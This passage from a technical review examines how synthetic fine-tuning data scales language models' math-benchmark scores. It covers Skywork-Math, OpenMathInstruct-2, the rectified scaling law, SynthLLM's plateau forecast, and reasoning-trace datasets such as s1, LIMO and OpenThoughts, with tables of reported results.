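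They also argued that the extra data mostly makes a model more reliable. With only 7,500 examples, LLaMA-2 7B already solved 72.0 percent of MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. For the 70-billion-parameter version, this pass@256 score hardly changed as the data grew, while the average accuracy per attempt rose a lot. Pass@256 is a generous measure, though, because with 256 attempts a model can get a lucky answer from bad reasoning.

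The larger student models finished with higher MATH scores, at 44.9 percent for 13 billion parameters and 52.8 percent for 70 billion. Increasing the size tenfold, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, added about 12 points. At the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of improvement, the same gain would take a little over two doublings of the data.

### OpenMathInstruct-2: 14 million examples

Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) describe the largest of these sets in *OpenMathInstruct-2*. They had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct write about 592,000 new questions modeled on the MATH and GSM8K training sets. The model then wrote 32 solutions to each new question, and the team treated the most common answer as correct. Including the original questions, the set has 14 million question-solution pairs and about 607,000 unique questions.

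They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 5 and 14 million of these pairs and saw no sign of saturation on MATH, where the final score was 67.8 percent. Scores rose fairly slowly, however. The model trained on 1 million pairs already beat a competing model that scores 55.2, so the remaining 3.8 doublings added at most 12.6 points, or 3.3 per doubling. They also spread the examples in the smaller subsets as evenly as possible over the questions, so even the 1-million subset could include nearly all the questions, and most of the pairs added in the larger sets were more solutions to the same ones.

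Toshniwal's team broke the result down by MATH's five difficulty levels, comparing their model with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their model was 6.2 points ahead on Level 1, the easiest, and 15.7, 16.0, 18.5 and 17.1 points ahead on Levels 2 to 5. Its lead was about as large on the hardest problems as on the mid-level ones. Because this compares two finished models, it doesn't show whether the gains at each level were slowing.

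### Did Skywork-Math reach a plateau?

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) are the exception, because they reported in *Skywork-Math* that their scaling curve began to flatten. They used GPT-4 to write 2.1 million examples by three methods, starting mainly from the MATH training set. When returns seemed to diminish, they added 400,000 examples based on MATH's Level 4 and 5 problems and trained the same models further on the additions. The abstract still describes the curve as far from saturated.

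The overall MATH scores, collected from several of the team's experiments, support the abstract better than the plateau:

| Examples | LLaMA-2 7B | Mistral 7B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 15.2 | 27.8 | 39.9 |
| 360,000 | 29.4 | 39.7 | 43.7 |
| 1 million | 37.8 | 44.6 | – |
| 1.5 million | 40.5 | 45.9 | – |
| 2.16 million | 45.6 | 49.1 | 48.6 |
| 2.5 million, including the hard set | 47.7 | 51.2 | 49.9 |

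From 1 million to 2.16 million examples, LLaMA-2 gained about 7 points per doubling and Mistral about 4, compared with 5.5 and 4.6 between 60,000 and 360,000. Gains slowed between 1 million and 1.5 million examples, especially for Mistral, but then picked up again.

The results by difficulty level do show some flattening, at the easy end. These are Mistral's scores, with those of GPT-4 Turbo for comparison:

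| MATH level | 7,500 examples | 1 million | 2.1 million | With 400,000 hard examples added | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| 3 | 15.1 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 44.9 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 21.5 | 25.1 | 34.1 |

Mistral gained about 6 points per doubling on Level 1 up to 1 million examples. It gained almost nothing in the next doubling, and by then it had nearly caught up with GPT-4 Turbo. On Level 5, it gained about 2.4 points per doubling up to 1 million examples and 2.1 in the next doubling. In that last doubling, LLaMA-2 gained 5.8 points on Level 5 and DeepSeekMath gained 2.1. Level 5 has about 1,300 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about a point, and the gains for Mistral and DeepSeekMath could be partly noise.

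Slow growth is still a serious obstacle, because at 2.1 points per doubling, Mistral would need six more doublings, or about 130 million examples, to match GPT-4 Turbo on Level 5.

The hard examples had mixed results. They raised overall MATH scores by about 2 points for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and by 1.2 for DeepSeekMath. Much of that gain might have come from adding data of any kind, since 400,000 examples are a quarter of a doubling, and an increase of that size was worth 1 to 2 points at the previous rate. Zeng's team didn't test 400,000 more ordinary examples for comparison. On Level 5, Mistral gained 3.6 points, while the other two models' scores fell slightly. LLaMA-3-8B and Llemma-7B, two further base models, didn't improve on MATH.

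The other teams' curves are weak evidence against a plateau at this size. Xwin-Math's MATH set stopped at 480,000 examples, well before the point where Zeng's team thought the returns were shrinking. MathScale reached 2 million, but LLaMA-2 scored 31 percent at that size and had far more easy problems left to learn. OpenMathInstruct-2 went much further, but it used a newer base model and a different teacher.

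### Errors, repetition or difficulty?

Wrong answers in the training examples are an obvious possible cause of any slowing in Skywork-Math. Zeng and colleagues put GPT-4's accuracy on MATH at about 50 percent and inferred that roughly half of their examples might contain mistakes. That estimate could be too pessimistic, since they list the same model at 57.0 percent elsewhere, and Li, Wang and colleagues list it at 64.5 percent. Graders differ in which answer formats they accept, which alone can shift a MATH score by up to 5 points.

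Filtering out errors didn't help. Zeng's team trained a model to recognize correct solutions and used it to select a million examples, about 80 percent of them correct. LLaMA-2 and Mistral both scored about 1.4 points lower on MATH when trained on these than when trained on a random million. The filter had mostly kept easy problems, for which GPT-4's solutions are more often right.

Other teams faced the same trade-off. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues chose not to discard problems on which GPT-3.5's answers disagreed, because it was consistent only on easy problems. When Toshniwal and colleagues required 24 of 32 solutions to agree, a trial set shrank from 381,000 examples to 160,000 and the student model's score fell from 50.1 to 42.0, although the smaller set must account for part of the drop.

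Two experiments avoid this problem, one by keeping the questions fixed and the other by adding errors on purpose. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 69 of 100 sampled questions correctly. In a set of 5,000 examples, they replaced the 26 percent of solutions that GPT-4 marked wrong with GPT-4's own, and the student model's average score went from 11.5 to 11.1. Toshniwal's team added wrong solutions to sets of at least 256,000 examples and saw little or no harm when these made up as much as 20 percent of the set. Neither experiment tested millions of examples with half the answers wrong, so errors could still have lowered Skywork-Math's scores somewhat.

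The choice of teacher can matter even when every final answer is correct. Toshniwal's team compared solutions by the 405-billion-parameter Llama with solutions by the 8-billion-parameter student itself, matched question by question. The student scored 37.9 percent after training on the larger model's solutions and 30.1 percent after training on its own. The team suspects that the student more often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

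There is better evidence that repetition limits the gains. Toshniwal's team built several sets of 256,000 pairs each, varying only the number of unique questions. Going from 1,000 to 6,500 questions raised the MATH score by 10.5 points. Li and Wang's team compared ways of writing new questions and found little difference at 7,500 or 30,000 examples. With more data, writing entirely new questions or adding a constraint to existing ones worked better than changing only the numbers or the setting. *System-2 Mathematical Reasoning via Enriched Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that scores fell when the researchers expanded MetaMathQA, which already consisted largely of reworded questions, with more solutions to old problems.

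It's less clear that repetition affected Skywork-Math. Zeng's team tried more varied seed problems at 360,000 examples, and MATH scores changed by –0.3 to +1.2 points.

Their check for leaked test questions had a much larger effect. They had already removed examples that shared a run of 30 words or symbols with a MATH test question. Lowering the limit to 10 removed another 60,000 examples, under 3 percent of the set, and MATH scores fell by 8 to 12 points. LLaMA-2 dropped to 37.5 percent, about what it scored when trained on a random million examples. Zeng's team attributed the drop to the loss of certain problem types, since a stock phrase such as "Let x and y be nonzero real numbers" is enough to trigger the stricter filter.

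Some of those examples might also have been close paraphrases of test questions. Toshniwal's team used a language model to look for such paraphrases in their own data and removed about 50,000 of 569,000 new questions, including some that word matching would have missed. Neither explanation is complete, because LLaMA-2 and Mistral learned less from the 60,000 removed examples alone than from a random 60,000. But the drop is a reason for caution about the whole Skywork-Math curve, since part of its rise could come from examples that happen to resemble the test.

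The difficulty of the training problems is the explanation that best fits the level-by-level scores. If most of the problems are ordinary, scores on the easy levels approach their ceiling first, which slows the overall gain even while scores on the hard levels keep rising at the same pace. Adding harder problems should then help more than adding ordinary ones. With 360,000 training examples, LLaMA-2 scored 7.3 points higher on MATH when the examples were selected for difficulty rather than at random, but the difference was less than a point for Mistral and DeepSeekMath. Li, Yuan and colleagues found that on GSM8K, variants of problems with more than three steps helped LLaMA-2 more than variants of easier problems.

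### GSM8K and MATH are now nearly full

Current models have little left to gain on GSM8K or MATH. Toshniwal and colleagues listed Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct at 95.9 percent on GSM8K and 85.0 percent on MATH. Later in 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* scored 95.3 percent on MATH500. LLaMA-2 7B had reached only 47.7 percent on the full MATH test after training on 2.5 million short solutions. The newer model had a stronger base and learned from long reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, but it does show that the earlier score wasn't the limit for 7-billion-parameter models.

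The older curves therefore can't show where hard reasoning stops improving. These student models also solved few of the much harder AIME 2024 problems. The 8-billion-parameter model that scored 67.8 percent on MATH after training on 14 million examples solved 3 of the 30, and the 70-billion-parameter version, trained on 5 million, solved 4.

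## Can a formula predict where the gains run out?

The logarithmic curve for MuggleMath fit its data well, but it would exceed 100 percent accuracy at about 3 million examples. To predict where the gains end, a formula needs a term for the level at which scores settle. The rectified scaling law has such a term, and in its best-known use with synthetic data, it forecasts that math scores level off near 300 billion tokens.

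### From the power law to the rectified law

For pretraining, researchers often write the loss (the prediction error on held-out text) as

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants to fit. Extra parameters shrink the first term, extra data shrinks the second, and neither changes *E*. In fine-tuning, the size of the model is usually fixed, so the first term is a constant and can be absorbed into *E*:

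$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

This ordinary power law fails for small datasets, because the first term grows without limit as *D* approaches zero. A pretrained model can already solve some problems before any fine-tuning, so its error starts at a finite level. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, corrected this by adding a constant to the denominator:

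$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

The new constant, *D_l*, represents what the model learned in pretraining. With no fine-tuning data the error is *B*/*D_l* + *E*, so for a given *B*, a larger *D_l* means a lower starting error. Lin's team call it the "pre-learned data size", but the formula adds it to *D* raised to the power β, so the equivalent number of examples is *D_l* to the power 1/β. Fine-tuning on that many examples halves the error that data can remove.

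The exponent β sets how quickly the removable error shrinks as *D* grows. Once *D* is large, each doubling of *D* divides that error by about 2^β.

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It applies only to a particular model, training method, kind of data, and benchmark. A small model, a weak teacher, or faulty test questions could all raise it, so a high *E* doesn't by itself show that the model is too small.

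The numbers below are invented. Both columns use *B* = 60,000, β = 0.5 and *E* = 15, and the rectified law also has *D_l* = 1,000, which is equivalent to a million examples.

| Examples | Error under the ordinary power law | Error under the rectified law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 75 |
| 62,500 | 255 | 63 |
| 250,000 | 135 | 55 |
| 1 million | 75 | 45 |
| 4 million | 45 | 35 |
| 16 million | 30 | 27 |
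| 64 million | 22.5 | 21.7 |

The two laws nearly agree at the bottom of the table, but only the rectified law gives possible error rates at the top. Its curve is also S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. Each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by about four points at first, five around a million examples, and then progressively less. Gains can therefore grow before they shrink, as Xwin-Math's did on MATH, whereas under an ordinary power law they shrink from the start.

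Lin and colleagues tested the rectified law on 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for translation, summarization and a mixture of instruction tasks, using datasets that ranged from 200 examples to 1.6 million. The law differed from the measured losses by an average of 0.007 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.036 for an ordinary power law with the same number of constants. These were mostly conventional language tasks, and the team measured loss, not the share of problems solved.

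### SynthLLM, up to 7.4 million examples

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to SynthLLM. The team selected about 520,000 math documents from the web and had a Mistral model write questions based on them. Some questions came directly from a document or imitated it. Others combined concepts from one document, or from several documents linked by a random walk much like MathScale's. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen math model wrote the answers, which the team didn't check.

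They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on seven sets, doubling from 100,000 examples to 3.2 million and ending at 7.4 million. They then fitted the rectified law to the error rate on MATH, measuring *D* in tokens. For the 3B and 8B models, they fitted the curve to the six smaller sets and used the largest, which has 4.5 billion tokens, to test its forecast. The last two measurements for each model were:

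| Model | MATH, 3.2 million examples | MATH, 7.4 million examples | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 32.9 | 37.4 | 3.7 |
| 3B | 54.3 | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| 8B | 66.1 | 71.3 | 4.3 |

Qin and colleagues report that the fitted curves accurately forecast the 60.0 and 71.3 percent results. An ordinary power law couldn't fit the 3B model's results. The 1B model had the smallest exponent, 0.34, though that alone doesn't show that its size was the limit.

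None of the three models had plateaued. The 8B model's score on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, also rose from 30.2 to 33.0 percent over the last step.

### Is there a plateau near 300 billion tokens?

The plateau in the paper's abstract comes entirely from extending the fitted curves. At about 600 tokens per example, 300 billion tokens would be roughly 490 million examples, or 67 times the largest set the team trained on. They tested the forecast over an increase of only 2.3 times.

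The projections for larger sets also show nothing special at 300 billion. Only the first row of the table below is measured, and each gain is per doubling of set size from the previous row.

| Tokens | 3B accuracy | Gain per doubling | 8B accuracy | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0 | – | 71.3 | – |
| 10 billion | 64.6 | 4.0 | 73.2 | 1.6 |
| 50 billion | 74.7 | 4.3 | 78.6 | 2.3 |
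| 300 billion | 80.9 | 2.4 | 81.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 trillion | 83.1 | 1.3 | 82.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 trillion | 84.4 | 0.7 | 83.2 | 0.3 |

The gains shrink gradually, falling by almost half before 300 billion tokens, and the 3B model would still gain 3.5 points after that. In a softer version of the abstract on Microsoft's web page for the paper, Qin and colleagues write that gains "gradually diminish" near 300 billion tokens. That wording describes the projections better than "plateau" does. A rectified curve keeps getting closer to its limit and never peaks, which conflicts with the paper's claim that the 8B model peaks at 1 trillion tokens.

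The limits themselves are a reason for doubt. The 3B model's projected error falls by 2.6 points from 250 billion tokens to 1 trillion, and by 1.3 points from 1 trillion to 4 trillion. If the gains keep halving with every fourfold increase, 1.3 points remain after that, so the score would settle near 86 percent. The same calculation gives the larger 8B model a lower limit, 84 percent.

The 3B model would thus end up better than the 8B model, and it is already projected to lead by 83.1 to 82.6 at 1 trillion tokens. Both are Llama models trained on the same data, and the 8B model was well ahead wherever the team measured both. The 3B model might really overtake it, but the projected lead is much more likely to come from errors in the fit.

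The projections don't continue smoothly from the measurements. The 8B model gained 4.3 points per doubling over its last measured step, but its projected gains are 1.6 over the next step and 2.3 over the one after that. Under the rectified law, gains can't rise again once they start to fall. The fitted curve may run a couple of points below the measured score, or the projections may count tokens differently.

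Even a perfectly fitted formula would predict only the effect of adding more data of the same kind. With 7.4 million examples, Qin's team had about 14 questions per source document. To reach 490 million from the same documents, they would need more than 900 questions per document. In a separate experiment with 2,000 documents, they wrote up to 150 questions per document by recombining concepts, and an 8B model kept improving as they added questions. Rewording the questions, or rewriting them for different imagined people, stopped helping earlier. At 150 questions per document, the full collection would give about 78 million examples, or nearly 50 billion tokens. Beyond that, the curve could flatten sooner than the formula predicts if the questions become repetitive, or keep rising if new documents are added.

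The teacher could also limit the scores. Toshniwal and colleagues listed the instruction-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen math model at 85.0 percent on MATH, almost exactly where the two projections level off. That may be a coincidence, since the fit didn't use the teacher's score. But if the students are approaching their teacher's level, a better teacher would raise the limit even if model size stayed the same.

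### Why six points can't locate the limit

The rectified law has four constants to fit. Lin's team had about fifteen measurements per curve, and Qin's team had six. With so few measurements, very different constants can fit equally well. The first curve below is the invented one from earlier, which levels off at an error of 15 percent. The second levels off at 5 percent, with an exponent of 0.40 instead of 0.50 and a starting error of 80 instead of 75.

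| Examples | Error if the limit is 15 | Error if the limit is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| 200,000 | 56.5 | 56.4 |
| 400,000 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| 800,000 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 1.6 million | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| 3.2 million | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| 7.4 million | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| 490 million | 17.6 | 11.7 |

No experiment could distinguish these curves using only the first six rows. MATH has 5,000 test questions, so a score around 65 percent has a standard error of about 0.7 points. At 7.4 million examples the curves differ by only half a point, so a correct forecast there would support both, but at 490 million they are six points apart.

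*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the general problem for pretraining. When a formula adds several power laws together and the data cover a narrow range, the terms look almost alike, and small amounts of noise cause large errors when the formula is extrapolated beyond that range. One of the paper's remedies is to take differences between successive points, which cancels *E*, and then fit the other constants.

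Lin's team avoided relying on the full formula when data were scarce. They wanted to predict which of their models would be best after fine-tuning on a whole dataset, using at most 1/512 of it. Fitting the rectified law gave an average correlation of 0.59 between predicted and actual results. A simpler method reached 0.66 by fitting a straight line through the larger subsets on logarithmic axes and dropping the smaller ones once they departed from the line. A straight line has only two constants, so noise distorts the fit less, but it can't locate a plateau.

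### Power laws with no ceiling

Other researchers have fitted power laws that have no limit. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the idea that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches style. They trained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 15,000 examples of math, coding, instruction-following or questions that take several steps of reasoning. The math data were GSM8K's human-written problems, and the largest models had 70 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy *P* as

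$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

In the formula, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. For Llama-3-8B on math, the constants *a* and *b* are 19.47 and 7.66, which makes the factor about 1.09. The formula gives 62 percent accuracy at 7,500 examples. The next doubling would add six points, and the one after that would add more than six.

This kind of power law therefore predicts that gains per doubling keep *growing*, while the rectified law predicts that they eventually shrink. Both can fit the data they came from, because Raghavendra's team stopped at a few thousand examples, where accuracy was still far below 100 percent. Extending their formulas gives absurd results:

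| Model and task | Largest training set | Examples at which the formula reaches 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, math | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| Llama-3-8B, math | 7,500 | 280,000 |
| Llama-3-8B, coding | 10,000 | 19 trillion |

OpenMathInstruct-2 has 14 million examples, far more than the 280,000 in the second row. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it solved about 91 percent of the problems in GSM8K.

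The fits are still useful evidence about small datasets. Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes and found that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added data. If they had judged the models only on style, they would have seen a plateau almost at once.

### Can more data make up for a smaller model?

The rectified law describes one model at a time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a joint law for model size *N* and fine-tuning data *D*:

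$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}D^{\beta}} + E$$

The pretraining formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, so a small model has its own limit because the size term remains however much data it gets. Zhang's formula multiplies the two factors, so models of every size approach the same *E*, though smaller ones need more data to get there. Much of the argument about whether hard problems need larger models depends on which form is right.

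Zhang's team trained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization, with up to 25 million examples. When they updated all of a model's weights, they got these exponents:

| Task | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Extra data worth as much as doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11 times |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5 times |
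| Summarization | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7 times |

Doubling the model size helped more than doubling the data on every task. For English to German, it cut the removable loss by about 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for doubling the data. The data exponents were even smaller (0.025 to 0.081) with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The training method can therefore also make a curve look flat.

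On results left out of the fit, the multiplying form was more accurate than the adding form for all three tasks, though only barely for summarization (errors of 0.0066 and 0.0072). When LoRA and another parameter-efficient method were included, the adding form was slightly better for summarization. Zhang and colleagues chose the multiplying form but describe the two as performing similarly. Both forms had large errors for the 16-billion-parameter model on English–Chinese translation, which the team attributed to unstable pretraining of that model and to having only four model sizes to fit.

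*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* adds some support for the multiplying form. The fractional gain from more data hardly depended on model size, which is what that form predicts if *E* is small. But with so few examples, a limit for each model size might not have appeared yet.

Neither project tested hard math, and a formula that predicts loss may not predict how many problems a model solves. Zhang's team also scored the quality of the translations and summaries, and in most settings lower loss meant better output. But when they updated all the weights of English–German models of different sizes, the correlation between loss and quality was only –0.18.

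SynthLLM's results don't settle whether models of different sizes share the same error limit, *E*. Qin's team gave each model its own *E*, but the limits of 14 and 16 percent are so close, and so poorly determined, that the 3B and 8B models could easily share one.

### How far ahead can researchers forecast?

A formula can predict results at much larger scales under the right conditions. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining on a mix of natural web documents and versions rewritten by a model, for instance as tutorials or question-and-answer lists. They fitted a formula to many small runs, covering eleven different shares of rewritten text, and used it to predict the loss of a run with 33 times as much computation. The actual loss was within 1.1 percent of the prediction.

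This doesn't make the SynthLLM forecast more credible. Roberts's team predicted how well a model encodes ordinary text, and they had far more runs to fit than Qin's team. They also increased model size along with the data, so they weren't trying to find where a model of fixed size stops improving.

One of their results is relevant to whether a teacher limits how good its student can get. Their largest model predicted text better than the model that did the rewriting on 10 of 16 web sources, with about a tenth of the training computation, though it was slightly worse on average across all 16. However, most of its training text was natural, whereas a SynthLLM student learns every answer from its teacher.

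Benchmark scores are generally harder to forecast than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reviewed pretraining experiments and found that, more often than not, scores on a given task didn't follow a predictable curve. Some scores improved suddenly and others got worse before getting better. A formula that fit well in one setting didn't necessarily fit well in another. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that no simple family of formulas covers all these shapes. They trained a neural network to predict how the curves continue, and its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula.

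*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) accurately forecast average performance over many tasks, but found individual tasks often hard to predict. A MATH score is also an average, over easy and hard problems, so its curve can look smooth and predictable even if accuracy on the hardest problems has stopped improving or has only just started to.

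## Do long reasoning traces keep helping from a thousand examples to a million?

The short solutions of 2023 and 2024 leave out the false starts and checks that go into solving a hard problem. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how much a model gains from writing these out, but OpenAI didn't publish its method. Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 then made long reasoning traces visible to users, so other developers could train on them. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6 on AIME 2024 without reinforcement learning.

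The length of the traces matters a great deal. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) started with 12,000 examples whose traces averaged about 11,600 tokens. They then used cue words such as "but wait" to find and remove self-reflection, which reduced the average to 328 tokens. The student model's score fell from 34.0 to 5.0 on AIME 2024 and from 84.0 to 61.8 on MATH500.

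### The case for a thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 by repeatedly picking a subject area at random and then a question from it, favoring questions with long traces.

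Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0. The score rose to 56.7 when the team made the model reason longer by adding the word "Wait" where its trace would have ended. The team graded only 53.6 percent of the training solutions as correct.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a general claim from this kind of result in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small math model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger reasoning models solved too often. Their student trained on the remaining 817 problems scored 57.1 on AIME and 94.8 on MATH. They reported scores of 6.5 and 59.2 for earlier SFT models trained on about 100 times as much data.

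Their "less is more" hypothesis is that a model that learned the relevant mathematics in pretraining can learn to use it from a few traces that lay out the reasoning well. Yu and colleagues take a similar view in their survey, describing reasoning SFT as less dependent on data quantity, with fewer than 1,000 examples often enough and ten enough in extreme cases. They also warn that many findings in this field are only correlational.

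LIMO's comparison with earlier models confounds the number of training examples with the kind of reasoning trace, because NuminaMath, the older dataset it highlights, consists mostly of short solutions.

### Did scores really stop rising at 1,000?

The best evidence that extra examples add little comes from *s1*, where Muennighoff and colleagues also trained the same model on the full pool and on 1,000 examples chosen at random:

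| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 selected | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,029 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

(GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 GPQA questions.) The full pool beat the selected thousand by one AIME problem, but the 95 percent interval for the difference is –13.3 to +20 points. The full pool is 5.9 doublings larger, so the interval still allows a gain of more than 3 points per doubling.

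The random thousand is a better baseline for measuring the effect of quantity because it resembles the full pool in difficulty. Going from the random thousand to the full pool raised the AIME score by 16.6 points, or 2.8 per doubling. Careful selection added 13.3 points, about as much as nearly five doublings. This suggests that more data was still helping, and that selection let the student start from a much higher score. However, the gap between the random thousand and the full pool is only five AIME problems, and each score comes from one training run.

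Another rough curve comes from three 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's traces. One used new traces for the *s1* questions, another used the public Bespoke-Stratos set, and the third used DeepSeek's own data. The first row is from Guha and colleagues, and the rest are from Muennighoff and colleagues.

| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
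| 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

AIME scores rise by 1.6 points per doubling of the data over the first step and 1.7 over the second, while scores on the other two benchmarks don't rise. The three teams used different questions and training settings, so the steady rise may be partly luck. Still, a thousand examples look like about enough for MATH500 but not for AIME. Muennighoff's team called it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's 800,000.

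The value of hand-picked problems is also in some doubt. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared LIMO's examples with OpenThoughts examples that it labels "low quality". With unaltered prompts, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.0 on AIME 2025 after training on the OpenThoughts examples and 40.0 after training on LIMO's. LIMO's examples did better in one of the settings with altered prompts.

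### A thousand experiments at 31,600 examples

OpenThoughts, by Guha and colleagues, is the most thorough public study of how to build a large set of reasoning traces. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, mostly by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples, which is halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. They varied one step of the recipe at a time and kept an option that worked well before moving on to the next step.

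These are some of the results for the math data. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition that feeds into AIME) and MATH500, with standard errors of about a point.

| Step | Option | Score | Alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | OpenMathInstruct-2 | 58.8 | Lowest-ranked source | 38.6 |
| Number of sources | One | 60.1 | Sixteen | 50.3 |
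| Choice of questions | Longest replies | 66.0 | Random | 56.6 |
| Answers per question | One | 66.0 | Sixteen | 63.6 |
| Choice of answers | Random | 64.8 | Checked by GPT | 61.4 |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | 71.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 |

The best math questions were the synthetic ones from OpenMathInstruct-2, which an earlier team had paired with short solutions, and human-written competition problems, tied at 58.5. Guha's team selected questions by having GPT-4.1-mini answer each one and keeping those with the longest replies, an easily computed sign of difficulty.

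The experiment on answers per question fixed the total at 31,600 examples, so using sixteen answers per question left only about 2,000 different questions. With one-sixteenth as many questions, math scores fell by 2.4 points, not much more than the noise. The number of answers made little difference for science and code. The team still adopted sixteen answers because this let them build a far larger set from the same questions.

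No method of removing wrong answers clearly beat keeping everything. With an older OpenThoughts set of 114,000 examples, checking answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter student model's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1 to 64.5.

The results for teachers were the most surprising:

| Teacher | Teacher's own AIME 2025 score | Student's math average |
|---|---|---|
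| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 62.7 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0 | 64.8 |

The teacher with the highest AIME score produced the weakest student. R1 also scores slightly higher than QwQ on average across the team's twelve benchmarks, yet QwQ was the better teacher. Gains that flatten with one teacher may therefore continue with another, even one that is no better at solving the problems.

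### From 316 examples to 1.2 million

Guha and colleagues also plotted data scaling curves for the winning recipe at each step, from 316 examples to 31,600. Scores rose with more data, more clearly for math and code than for science. Improvements to the recipe mostly shifted the whole curve upward. Changes to the sources, the question filter and the teacher had the largest effects.

The full set, OpenThoughts3, has 850,000 math, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples. Each math question has sixteen answers, so the math portion contains only about 53,000 different questions. The table shows how the same 7-billion-parameter student performed after training on part of the set and on all of it.

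| Benchmark | Before training | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million | Gain per doubling | Teacher (QwQ-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 | 3.4 | 62.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 53.0 | 86.8 | 93.5 | 1.9 | 98.8 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 0.3 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 0.8 | 65.0 |

Guha's team concluded that many benchmarks were still improving at a million examples, while AMC and MATH500 were saturating. Over this range, the average of the three math benchmarks rose by about 2.1 points each time the number of examples doubled. Replacing R1 with QwQ as the teacher added 6.8 points to the same average at 31,600 examples, about as much as three doublings would add at that rate.

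The MATH500 plateau is probably due more to the grading than to the student model. R1 scores 89.6 in this evaluation but 97.3 in DeepSeek's report, as cited by Muennighoff's team. Something in the setup, perhaps the way the grader extracts answers, seems to cap scores near 90. Changing only the extraction tool raised one OpenThoughts model's score from 84.4 to 89.0.

More data didn't improve scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. On its multiple-choice questions, the student scored 12.7 before training and 10.2 afterward. QwQ, which generated the training traces, scored only 10.3, so its traces could hardly have taught the student to answer such questions, and the result doesn't necessarily reflect the limit of a small model.

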